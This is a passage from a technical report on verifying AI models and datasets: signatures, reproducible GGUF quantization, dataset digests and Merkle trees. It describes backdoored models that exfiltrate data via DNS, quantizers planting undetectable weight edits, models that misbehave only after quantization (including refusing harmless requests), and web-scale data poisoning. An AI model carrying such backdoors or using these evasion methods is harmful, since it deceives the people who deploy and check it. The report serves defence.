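Even when a signature covers every file, the producer may have trained harmful behaviour into the weights. A backdoored model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears, and until then the harmful behaviour looks like any other ability. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a backdoored AI agent that secretly sends out data through DNS lookups, which turn internet names into addresses. The paper points out that safetensors and model scanners protect only against code that runs when a model is loaded.

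An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by slipping examples into its training data, and the producer may then sign the model without knowing the backdoor is there. CoSAI tells producers to test their models as well as sign them.

If someone later discovers the backdoor, consumers can use the signed digests to help find affected copies. Until then, they can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do, for example by blocking an agent's connections to unknown servers.

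## Quantized copies that the original signature does not cover

Even a signature over every file of a release protects only people who run those files. Many people run a smaller, quantized copy, often made by a third party. Quantization rewrites a model's weights with fewer bits per number. This changes the bytes, so nobody can check the copy against the producer's signature.

Quantized copies are popular because they are smaller and run faster. *quantize*, the guide to the quantizer in the widely used open-source program llama.cpp, lists Llama 3.1 8B at about 16 gigabytes with 16 bits per weight and 4.9 gigabytes in a common 4-bit version. In the guide's test, the 4-bit version also generated text more than twice as fast. Quantized copies usually come as GGUF files, a format the llama.cpp project introduced in August 2023. One GGUF file holds a model's weights, metadata and tokenizer, according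 to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats.

### Quantizing a block of weights

A quantizer divides each tensor into short blocks. For each block, it stores a scale and replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code. Suppose a block has four weights and the codes run from 0 to 15, so each code takes 4 bits. The software that runs the model recovers each weight as scale × (code − 8).

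The simplest rule takes the scale from the weight furthest from zero, as the code in *ggml quants* does for a 5-bit format. In the block below that weight is −0.80, so the scale is 0.80 ÷ 8 = 0.10. A more careful quantizer tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error, and here 0.13 is better:

| Original weight | Code at scale 0.10 | Recovered | Code at scale 0.13 | Recovered |
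|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 12 | 0.40 | 11 | 0.39 |
| −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 2 | −0.78 |
| 0.13 | 9 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.13 |
| 0.26 | 11 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.26 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.0025 | | 0.0005 |

The original weights take 8 bytes at 16 bits each. The codes take 2 bytes, and a 16-bit scale takes another 2. Real blocks contain more weights, so the scales add less per weight. In the Q4_K format, whose layout appears in Modular's *block_Q4_K*, 256 weights take 144 bytes instead of 512.

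Rounding loses information, so a consumer cannot recover the bytes that the producer signed from the quantized copy. At scale 0.10, for example, weights of 0.11 and 0.13 both get the code 9. The GGUF file and the signed original have different digests. Even the tensor-level digest described earlier does not match, because it covers each tensor's number type and data.

The result can also depend on a sample text as well as the weights. llama.cpp can run the model on the text to compute an importance matrix, or imatrix, which the quantizer uses to determine which errors matter most. If the matrix gave −0.80 ten times the importance of the other three weights, the total errors in the example would be 0.0025 and 0.0041, and the quantizer would choose 0.10 after all.

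### Can the quantizer sign its own file?

On Hugging Face, a quantized copy usually names its source in the model card, which Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes as a simple text file with some metadata. For example, cmcmaster's *Update README.md* proposed adding metadata that lists `tencent/Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct` as the base model and "quantized" as the relation. Anyone can write such metadata about any file, and it includes no digest of the source.

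CoSAI says that whoever quantizes a model must sign the result, which can add a link to the signature chain described earlier. But *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this signature proves who made the copy, not that it was made faithfully from the signed source. A dishonest quantizer can add a backdoor, name the genuine source and still produce a valid signature.

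The lack of signature coverage matters less when the original producer makes the quantized copy. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts IBM's Granite models from safetensors to GGUF, then quantizes, tests and publishes them. Consumers who trust IBM for the original don't need to trust anyone else for the copy, but they still need IBM's signature on it.

Consumers with enough disk space can also verify the original and quantize it themselves. Those who don't do this depend on the honesty of the third party that made the quantized copy, unless somebody can repeat the quantization and get the same file.

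Ordinary software has a similar problem, because users run compiled programs instead of the source code that people can inspect. Reproducible builds address this by ensuring that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same bytes, so outsiders can check the published program. According to Liu and Tsai, more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux system, pass this test even when the testers vary the build conditions.

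### A survey of 198 popular repositories

In October 2026 Liu and Tsai published what they believe is the first measurement of how many popular GGUF files an outsider could reproduce. In August they had listed the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each repository they chose one file, preferably the 4-bit Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only its header.

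They then looked for the source weights, the importance matrix if the quantizer had used one, the version of the quantizing program, and the environment that built it, such as the compiler and processor type. None of the 198 repositories recorded enough to pass, but 148 lacked only the record of version and environment. That count is generous because, for an adapted model, they accepted the weights of the model it was adapted from. If the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file, only 111 supply both the weights and any importance matrix used.

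Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp release the publisher had used, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point setting discussed below.

Some of these files can be reproduced despite the score of zero. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone, but a verifier can guess the environment. Liu and Tsai reproduced at least three of the 198 sampled files that way. Adding the missing field should be easy, since the format's specification, *gguf.md*, allows new metadata without breaking existing models.

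### Rebuilding eight files

To find out what was missing in practice, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. All four belong to the publisher bartowski and contain versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. For each, bartowski publishes a full-precision GGUF file and the importance matrix, and names the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai quantized the full-precision files again and compared the SHA-256 digests of individual tensors rather than whole files, because the quantizer writes the importance matrix's local file path into the metadata.

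When the researchers used only the information on the model card, one of the eight files matched. They then supplied two settings that the card omits. The first is the recipe, meaning the number type of each tensor. The second concerns how the quantizing program rounds. It made a difference on arm64 processors, found in recent Apple computers, but not on x86 processors, found in most PCs and servers.

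| File | Tensors | Matched from the card alone, x86 | With both settings, x86 | With both settings, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 at best | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
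| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

Seven of the eight files matched completely on x86 and five on arm64.

The recipe matters because Q4_K_M is a preset that mixes number types, and publishers can change the mix. Bartowski had changed the types of 75 to 100 tensors in each Qwen3.5 model. A verifier can read the actual types in the file's header, but the model card gives only the preset's name. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 quantized versions of the smallest model that bartowski offers. They could not reproduce any from the preset's name alone, but they reproduced all 23 on x86 when they used the types from the header.

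The two near misses on arm64 are harmless. In each, one tensor has blocks of only zeros. The two kinds of processor store different codes for these blocks, but the scale is zero, so the recovered weights are the same. The 7B model's Q4_K_M file never matched. It was made with an older llama.cpp release that adapts the quantizing code to the processor of the machine that compiles it, and the researchers could not find out which machine bartowski had used.

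An importance matrix computed from the same model and text as bartowski's did not match it exactly in any of its 186 entries. The values typically differed by only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new matrix changed 141 of 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself, not just the text used to compute it.

These files show that exact rebuilding is possible, but not how often it would work, because they all come from one publisher, whom the researchers call a best case for disclosure. A match also traces a quantized file only to bartowski's full-precision GGUF file, not to the safetensors files that Alibaba released. Liu and Tsai tested the conversion from safetensors to GGUF on one further repository and reproduced bartowski's file exactly from Alibaba's.

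### How one compiler setting changes the output

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both operations in one step and round once. When a compiler merges the two operations into one step, this is called floating-point contraction.

Suppose we calculate 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 with three significant digits. The product is 1.0201. The two-step calculation rounds it to 1.02 before subtracting, so the answer is 0. The merged calculation rounds only at the end and gives 0.0001. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference this small can change which one the quantizer picks, and a different scale can lead to different codes, as in the four-weight example.

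Liu and Tsai quantized one Qwen model into four formats on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, using the same release of llama.cpp. Each machine gave the same result every time it repeated a job. But with default compiler settings, the two machines' results matched for only one format, Q8_0, which does not search for a scale. The Apple machine's compiler merges multiplication and addition into one step by default, while the PC's default build uses only basic x86 instructions, which have no merged step. After Liu and Tsai turned this merging off with `-ffp-contract=off`, the results matched for all four formats.

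Turning it off barely affects quality. The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). Perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and Tsai measured this for only one model, one format and one text.

A llama.cpp contributor had already traced the differences to contraction and, in July 2026, proposed turning it off by default for quantization. The proposal was still open in September.

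### A signed record of how the copy was made

Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a record of everything that determines the file:

| Part of the record | What it contains | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Digest of the full-precision file | To start from the same source |
| Recipe | Number type of each tensor | A preset's name can hide changes |
| Calibration data | Digest of the exact importance matrix | A recomputed matrix gives a different file |
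| Build environment | llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and floating-point settings | Different builds can choose different scales |
| Other components | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | They are part of the GGUF file and affect what the model does |

With this record, an outsider can quantize the source again and compare digests. Liu and Tsai want independent rebuilders to do this and publish signed results in a transparency log, so users can look up a file without rebuilding it. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file. But if nobody has rebuilt a file, the log contains no warning about it, so users should look for a confirmed match from a rebuilder they trust.

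To link the copy to the original producer, someone also has to check the conversion from the signed safetensors files to the full-precision GGUF file. Otherwise a dishonest quantizer could alter the weights before the step the record describes.

### Checking a random sample

Rebuilding a whole quantized model takes time, so a verifier might prefer to check a few random blocks of the file. The signed record would include the root of a Merkle tree over the file's blocks. For each check, the verifier would request a block with its proof, quantize the same source weights again and compare the result with the block.

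If an attacker has altered *m* of *N* units and the verifier makes *k* independent random checks, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k
```

If 10 of 10,000 units are altered, a randomly chosen unit is unaltered with probability 0.999. A verifier who opens *k* random units, possibly repeating some, has a 95% chance of finding an altered one when 0.999 to the power *k* is about 0.05. That makes *k* equal to ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. A verifier who never opens the same unit twice needs to open about 2,590. If only one unit is altered, that verifier needs to open 9,500 for the same 95% chance.

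A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. Liu and Tsai calculate that a verifier would have to open about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered blocks. The verifier may also have to download all 14 gigabytes of source weights to authenticate those used in each check. If so, rebuilding the whole file is the better choice.

### Edits that look like honest differences

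A verifier who cannot match the build environment exactly could accept small differences and look for suspicious ones. Liu and Tsai tested this on a Qwen model in the Q4_K format. Honest builds with and without contraction differed in 0.22% of the weights, typically by 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in that tensor. An attacker who changes a weight's quantized code by one step typically moves the weight by about 27% of that standard deviation.

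A test that counts large changes can therefore detect random tampering, but only above a certain amount. This threshold rises with the number of build environments the verifier has to allow for. For the environments in the study, an attacker could hide about two million one-step edits among 1.1 billion weights.

Well-chosen edits can be much smaller. The researchers slightly changed the stored numbers that represent a single word, keeping each change too small for their tests to detect. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they report. An exact rebuild would have caught it, because any edit changes the digest. Liu and Tsai therefore rely on exact matching rather than statistics.

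### What an exact rebuild does not catch

An exact rebuild confirms that the quantizer followed the recorded steps, but not that the source weights are safe. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) describes models trained to behave normally at full precision and misbehave after ordinary GGUF quantization. The tests covered three models and nine GGUF number types, with reported effects of 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting chosen content and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests.

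In this attack the producer is the attacker, and the quantizer can be honest. Both signatures are valid and every rebuild matches. Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a small model and did not get a working attack, but they call that run preliminary. A consumer who wants protection against such models has to test the quantized copy itself, because tests of the original can miss the behaviour.

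A dishonest quantizer could also choose a harmful importance matrix. The signed record would show which matrix was used, and rebuilders would reproduce the file, but someone would still have to judge whether the matrix was harmful. The study does not cover formats that are quantized on graphics processors, such as GPTQ and AWQ, and these may not allow exact rebuilding. For those, Liu and Tsai suggest secure hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

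### The IETF draft on model lifecycles

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed records covering a model's whole life. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Sharif intends it to become a standard, but the IETF has not adopted it. The first version is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October. Liu and Tsai cite a second version, dated 26 August.

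The first version covers the training data, the weights, quantization, deployment and each answer the model gives. Every signed record includes the digest of the previous one, so a consumer can trace an answer back through the chain to the training data. Liu and Tsai's proposal covers only the step from full-precision weights to the quantized file.

Sharif's quantization record binds the digest of the source weights and the producer's signature on them to the digest of the quantized file. It also gives the quantization method, the tool's version and a digest of the tool's program file. For each layer, it lists digests from before and after quantization, with the largest and average squared error. Verifiers should reject a file whose errors are too large.

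The error limits could expose crude tampering, but small, targeted edits like those in Liu and Tsai's test can stay below them. The limits are also unlikely to stop the attack by Egashira and colleagues, although the draft lists it as a threat, because correct quantization of a malicious model produces ordinary errors.

The draft does not require the record to include the importance matrix or the number type of each tensor. The tool's digest identifies the program that the quantizer ran, but a verifier with a different kind of processor cannot tell from the digest which compiler settings to use. Someone with the source weights and this record may therefore be unable to rebuild the quantized file.

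## Datasets: lists of links, digests and signed records

Consumers of datasets, like consumers of models, can receive data that the producer's signature does not cover. Many large image datasets contain only an index, which is a list of web links with a caption or label for each. Consumers download the images from the websites that host them. A signature on the index protects the links and the captions or labels, but the owners of those websites can still change the images.

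Producers release links to save space and to avoid legal trouble. The pictures behind LAION-5B, an index of about five billion links, would take up several hundred terabytes, and republishing other people's photographs raises questions of copyright and privacy. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the larger *CommonPool* lists 12.8 billion images and comes with a script that each consumer runs to collect them from the web again.

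### Buying expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an outsider could change what these consumers receive. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner cannot edit the index, but can serve any picture at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because later consumers see different pictures from the ones the producer saw.

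They looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. For each dataset, they worked out what share of the images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar:

| Dataset | Released | Links (millions) | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 (at least) | Cryptographic digests of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the study |
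| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | None |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the study |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the study |
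| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Already had them |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Already had them |

The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the share on sale, from 0.02% to 0.79%. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of any of the datasets cost less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

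Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were for sale for less than $1,000 in total. The producer had taken nearly a year to collect the links, and some of the domains collected first had expired before release.

An attacker needs to replace very few images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model then gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. A similar attack made a safety filter mark a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time.

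To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each, logged the requests and answered every one with an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but they found no sign that anyone had done so. In CC3M, only one domain had both a new owner and visibly different images. The owner was a domain speculator who returned an advertisement for every picture.

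### Publishing digests, and what it costs

The researchers propose adding each image's SHA-256 digest to the index. The consumer's download program then hashes each image it receives and discards any that do not match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Three other datasets released after the paper first appeared (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) still had no digests when the researchers updated the paper.

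Digests only help if the download program checks them. The researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for FaceScrub, and one of the six for PubFig, could do so. About three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from a single program, img2dataset, so they added a digest check to it. The check is off by default, according to the program's documentation, PyPI's *img2dataset*.

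The documentation's example uses MD5, a hash function that lacks collision resistance. Someone who owned a website when the producer collected the dataset could therefore have prepared two pictures with the same digest and later swapped one for the other, an attack that SHA-256 prevents.

By default, img2dataset also resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG file. The digest in the index was computed from the original file, so consumers can check it only during the download. To detect later changes to the saved files, they need to record new digests.

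The remedy's main drawback is that it rejects harmless changes. Websites often compress, crop or resize their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original 3.3 million CC3M images from 2018. When they downloaded the dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Anyone who enforced the check would have lost 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online, and nearly all of them were probably harmless.

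COYO-700M instead includes perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture is resized or slightly changed. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

Replacing dead links can also change what a dataset contains. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that builds a collection of 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, another dataset of links. When a download fails permanently, the program takes a new link from the 1.7 million left over to keep the number of pictures right. Two people who run the program in different months can therefore end up with different collections.

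A digest also protects a picture only against changes made after the producer computes the digest. If COYO-700M's producer had downloaded the images again on release day to hash them, the index would have listed the digests of any poisoned pictures as genuine. Producers should therefore hash each picture when they first collect it.

The digests need protection too, since anyone who can alter the index can change a link and its digest together. Carlini and colleagues assume the maintainers are honest, and suggest public logs as a later improvement. If the producer signs the index, users can detect changes made by outsiders. One signature covers every link, caption and digest, and the digests let users check every picture.

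### Three meanings of "the same dataset"

The losses in CC3M depend on what the consumer counts as the same dataset. There are three common meanings:

| Two datasets are the same if they have | Changes that don't matter | Changes that do |
|---|---|---|
| the same files | None | Any change of byte, including re-saving |
| the same records in any order | Shuffling the records or packing them into different archives | Re-encoding a record |
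| the same content after decoding | Changing the file format or using lossless compression | Changing a value or a pixel |

The last meaning would not have saved many of the CC3M pictures, because JPEG compression discards detail, and a picture that a website has compressed again usually has slightly different pixels.

Most training programs shuffle the records, so a signature can usually ignore their order, and Gan and Ghodsi's system uses a hash that does not depend on it. But C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can also poison a model by changing the order of its training data. A producer who trains in a fixed order should therefore sign that order too.

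### One table, two files

Comparing content is harder than it sounds, even for a dataset of three rows. Here is one saved as CSV, a plain-text format for tables:

```
id,label,score
1,spam,0.5
2,ham,
3,spam,2.0
```

Another program might save it like this:

```
id,label,score
1,"spam",0.50
2,"ham",NA
3,"spam",2
```

By default, the widely used Python data library pandas reads the same table from both files. The first file is 44 bytes long and the second is 51, so their digests differ. Some Windows programs end each line with two characters instead of one, which would add four bytes to either file.

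Parquet, a compressed format common for large datasets, avoids the problem of quotation marks, but the same table can still produce files with different digests. Parquet stores a table column by column, in groups of rows, and the program that writes the file chooses the group size and compression method. The file also records the name and version of the software that wrote it, such as "parquet-cpp-arrow version 21.0.0-SNAPSHOT" in an example from Hugging Face's *Parquet Content-Defined Chunking*. Updating that software can therefore change the digest even if the data and settings stay the same.

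A canonical form for tables would leave out such details and fix the rest:

| Choice | Example of the difficulty |
|---|---|
| How to write numbers | 0.5 and 0.50 are equal, but the extra zero may show how precise a measurement was |
| How to mark missing values | "NA" can mean "not available", but it is also the country code for Namibia |
| Which type each column has | 007 may be the number 7 or a product code |
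| How to encode text | "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent |
| Whether order matters | Rows may be independent examples or successive moments in time |
| How to treat repeated rows | Dropping a duplicate changes how often the model sees that example |

*Same Data, Different Bytes* (Gao and Clark, 2026) settles most of these choices for datasets in JSON. Its method converts all text to one Unicode form, applies the canonicalization rules of RFC 8785 and computes a SHA-256 digest. It treats 34 and 34.0 as equal but 7 and "7" as different, and it ignores the order of fields in a record but not the order of items in a list. RFC 8785 can lose precision in long numbers, so the program reads its output back and compares every value with the original. If a number has changed, it reports that it cannot handle the data instead of reporting a mismatch.

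They tested the method on AI agents, which had to decide whether a forwarded dataset matched the owner's record before using it to answer a question. When the forwarded copy differed only in its encoding, the agents accepted it and answered correctly in 98.8% of trials, compared with 28.5% with an ordinary checksum. They correctly rejected altered data in 97.4% of trials, compared with 93.8% with the checksum. The 36 test datasets contained the kinds of re-encoding that the rules cover, so real data would probably cause more failures.

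Dataverse, a project that makes software for research archives, describes an older scheme in *Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF)*. The fingerprint stays the same when someone moves a table between the statistics programs SPSS and Stata, because UNF rounds the numbers before hashing them. An example in *unf*, the documentation of a program that computes the fingerprint, keeps four significant digits, so 1.2341 and 1.2344 both become 1.234. This is useful for citing data, but if someone signed such a fingerprint, an attacker could change every number slightly without detection.

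Unless producer and consumer have agreed on such rules, signing the exact files is safer, as it is for weights.

### What producers can sign today

Several existing formats can hold a dataset's digests, but not all of them include a signature:

| Mechanism | What it contains | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| OMS-style manifest | Path and digest of every file | Yes |
| Croissant description | Where the files are, how to read them, and an optional digest for each | No, unless the producer signs the description separately |
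| C2PA credential | Digests of the files, which the producer can group by purpose | Yes |
| Commit on Hugging Face | A hash that depends on every file in the repository | Only if the producer signs the commit |

The OMS manifest works as well for a folder of data as for model weights. But each file's entry takes about 130 bytes, so a million separate pictures would need a manifest of about 130 megabytes. If the producer packs the pictures into archives of 10,000, which is img2dataset's default, the manifest needs only 100 entries. A failed check then identifies the damaged archive but not the damaged picture. The producer also has to keep the archives, because packing the same pictures again can give different bytes.

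Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a format for describing datasets so that different programs can load them. Google Research's *Croissant* announced support from Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, three large dataset collections. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) makes the SHA-256 digest of each file optional but strongly recommends it for datasets with version numbers. Like other unsigned digests, these reveal damaged downloads but do not stop an intruder. Some of the specification's examples wrongly give 32-character values as SHA-256 digests, which have 64 characters, so a program that checked them would reject the correct file.

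A producer could sign the Croissant description with a detached signature, which would protect every file whose digest it lists and the instructions for reading the data. An attacker who can edit those instructions can mislabel a whole dataset, without changing the data files, by making a program read the wrong column as the label.

C2PA, the format for recording the origin of media, has a signature built in. Its guidance recommends one credential for a single-file dataset, and a top-level credential with a list of digests for a dataset with many files. Dataset formats generally have no room for a credential, so the producer stores it in a separate file. The list can divide the data into training, testing and evaluation partitions, which prevents someone from moving test questions into the training data unnoticed and inflating the model's test score.

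C2PA also suggests, too optimistically, that people can analyse the partitions to prove that the producer did not choose them to make the results look good. The credential fixes which partitions the producer signed, but the producer could have tried many divisions first and signed the one that gave the best results.

Consumers have long been able to check individual files on the hubs. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for digests to verify a large download, and a Hugging Face employee replied that the site's storage already named each large file by its SHA-256 digest. As with models, those digests come from the hub itself. Producers can sign a dataset's commits with GPG, but consumers have the same trouble finding the public key. NVIDIA's signed catalog and the Kaggle prototype both deal with models.

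### Finding what changed

A digest of a whole file shows that something changed but not what. If a company has already trained a model on the file, two wrong labels may call for a small correction, while thousands may call for an investigation. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) addresses this by hashing each cell of a table separately, along with its column name and row number. The cells of each column form a Merkle tree, and another tree joins the columns. The producer publishes the root of that tree on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, where it has the same role as a signed root.

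A consumer whose root doesn't match gets an authentic copy of the file, checks its root, and compares the two trees to find the altered cell. In tests, this method located every change exactly, but each trial changed only one cell of a small synthetic table. For a table of 50 rows and 30 columns, building the tree took 194.8 milliseconds, about 30 times as long as hashing row by row. At that speed, a table with a million rows would take more than an hour.

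The design as described pairs the last digest with itself when a level of the tree has an odd number of digests. An attacker could therefore add a copy of the last column, under the same name, to a three-column table without changing the root. Hashing the number of columns together with the root would fix this.

### Additions, deletions and new versions

Datasets change more often than finished models because producers add records, correct labels and remove material on request. With an ordinary file digest, they must hash the whole file again after each change. In some formats, a small edit also changes much of the file. When Hugging Face deleted one row from the middle of a Parquet file, the entire second half of the file changed because every later group of rows shifted.

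A Merkle tree over the records avoids most of this work. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes one for a dataset of sound recordings, with this digest for each record:

```
SHA-256(ID ‖ label ‖ digest of the recording ‖ digest of its features)
```

The features are numbers that a program computes from the recording. The producer signs the root, and the training program checks it before loading any data. An implementation should add the length of each field, as in the tensor digest described earlier.

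Suppose the dataset has 1,048,576 records, or 2 to the power 20. The cost of an update depends on the kind of change:

| Change | What the producer has to compute before signing the new root |
|---|---|
| Correct one label | 21 digests: the record's own and one on each of the 20 levels above |
| Add one record at the end | 2 digests: the record's own and a new root that joins it to the old one |
| Replace one record with a "deleted" marker | 21 digests |
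| Remove one record and close the gap | Up to about a million digests, but without reading the remaining records |

The figure for adding a record assumes a tree like those used in transparency logs. Such a tree also allows a short proof that the new version still contains all the old records in their original order.

Closing a gap is slower because every later record moves to a new place in the tree. But the producer can work from the stored digests, which take up about 34 megabytes. If the records were pictures of 130 kilobytes, the average listed on PyPI for web images, hashing them all again would mean reading about 136 gigabytes. The stored digests can be reused only if they don't depend on a record's position. In Ali and Cassioli's scheme, each digest covers the row number, so deleting row 10 changes the digest of every cell below it, a problem that permanent record IDs avoid.

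When a producer removes data in response to a deletion request, the old version of the dataset keeps its valid signature, and anyone with a copy can go on using and sharing it. The producer has to tell consumers which version is current, for example with the short-lived signed statements that The Update Framework uses. Lists of links have an advantage here, because a person who removes a photograph from their own website also removes it from all later downloads.

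The old list of digests can also reveal information about deleted records. If a record is only a telephone number, anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) hides the data by hashing it together with a random value, called a nonce. If a producer uses a separate nonce for each record, keeps it secret and destroys it along with the record, nobody can test guesses against the digest that remains. However, consumers need the nonces of the remaining records to check those records.

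Version numbers alone do not identify the data. For datasets that grow continuously, MLCommons recommends keeping the same version number when new data arrives and changing it only for larger revisions. Its example is a set of share prices with one file per year. In 2023, the files for 2000 to 2022 should have digests, but the 2023 file should not have one until the year is over. Until then, a signature on the description does not protect the newest prices. A producer who needs to protect them can save the prices in a separate file each day and sign each file once it is complete.

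Some producers use the digest as the dataset's name. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs for training software to detect dog droppings, is available under identifiers that depend on its exact contents. Any correction creates a new identifier, so researchers can cite one to show which version they used.

### Poison that was there before signing

A signature covers whatever the producer collected, including poisoned records. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack that no digest would detect. Many language datasets use copies of Wikipedia, which in 2022 were made on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers often revert malicious edits within minutes, but the program that made the copies went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before anyone reverted it.

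The researchers could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when the program would reach an article. By comparing these predictions with how long past reversions had taken, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves. They acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would have stopped an attack on that scale, but an attacker might need to poison only a few articles.

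The researchers suggest copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimate that a day's delay would let editors catch 90% of the bad edits they eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Either measure has to be applied before the copies are signed.

### Was a model trained on this dataset?

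A signed dataset also does not show which models were trained on it. C2PA's guidance lets a model's producer list the training data, with its digest, in the model's credential. This list is only the producer's signed claim, and it could omit other training data or include a dataset the producer never used.

A Merkle tree can prove that a particular record belongs to the signed dataset. For a dataset of about a million records, the proof consists of the record and 20 digests, which total 640 bytes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses such proofs and notes that they establish the integrity of the records but not that the training was done correctly.

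*ZKPROV* (2025) proposes stronger evidence by linking a language model to an approved dataset with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The method does not prove that the training computation was correct, and the producer must redo the dataset's cryptographic commitments whenever the data changes.

Showing that a producer did not use a dataset is harder. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), statistical tests can usually give evidence only that a model did learn from certain data. Formal proofs of the whole training process take a lot of computation, and some work only for tiny models. *Training Witnesses* instead aims to prove which data the producer did and did not use by checking random samples of the training process.

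## Checking signatures while a model loads: the Sentry system

Most consumers who check a signature do so once, when they download the files, so they miss any later change on disk. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. CoSAI recommends checking right after the download and, ideally, again just before a program loads the model into memory.

Checking signatures at every load takes time. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL with ordinary software, even though this language model, with 1.6 billion parameters, is small by current standards. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) put the time for a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes.

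The usual check also runs on the central processor (CPU), while large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. A file normally passes through the computer's main memory on its way to the GPU, and the CPU can hash it there. But NVIDIA's GPUDirect technology can copy a file straight from storage to GPU memory, so the CPU can't hash it on the way. Even without GPUDirect, an attacker with access to GPU memory could change the model after the CPU has checked it.

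Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, closes most of this gap by hashing the model after it has reached GPU memory.

### Hashing on the GPU

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, but they cannot share the work of hashing one long input with SHA-256, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Sentry therefore cuts the model into 8,192-byte blocks, has each thread hash one block, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. GPT2-XL has about a million such blocks.

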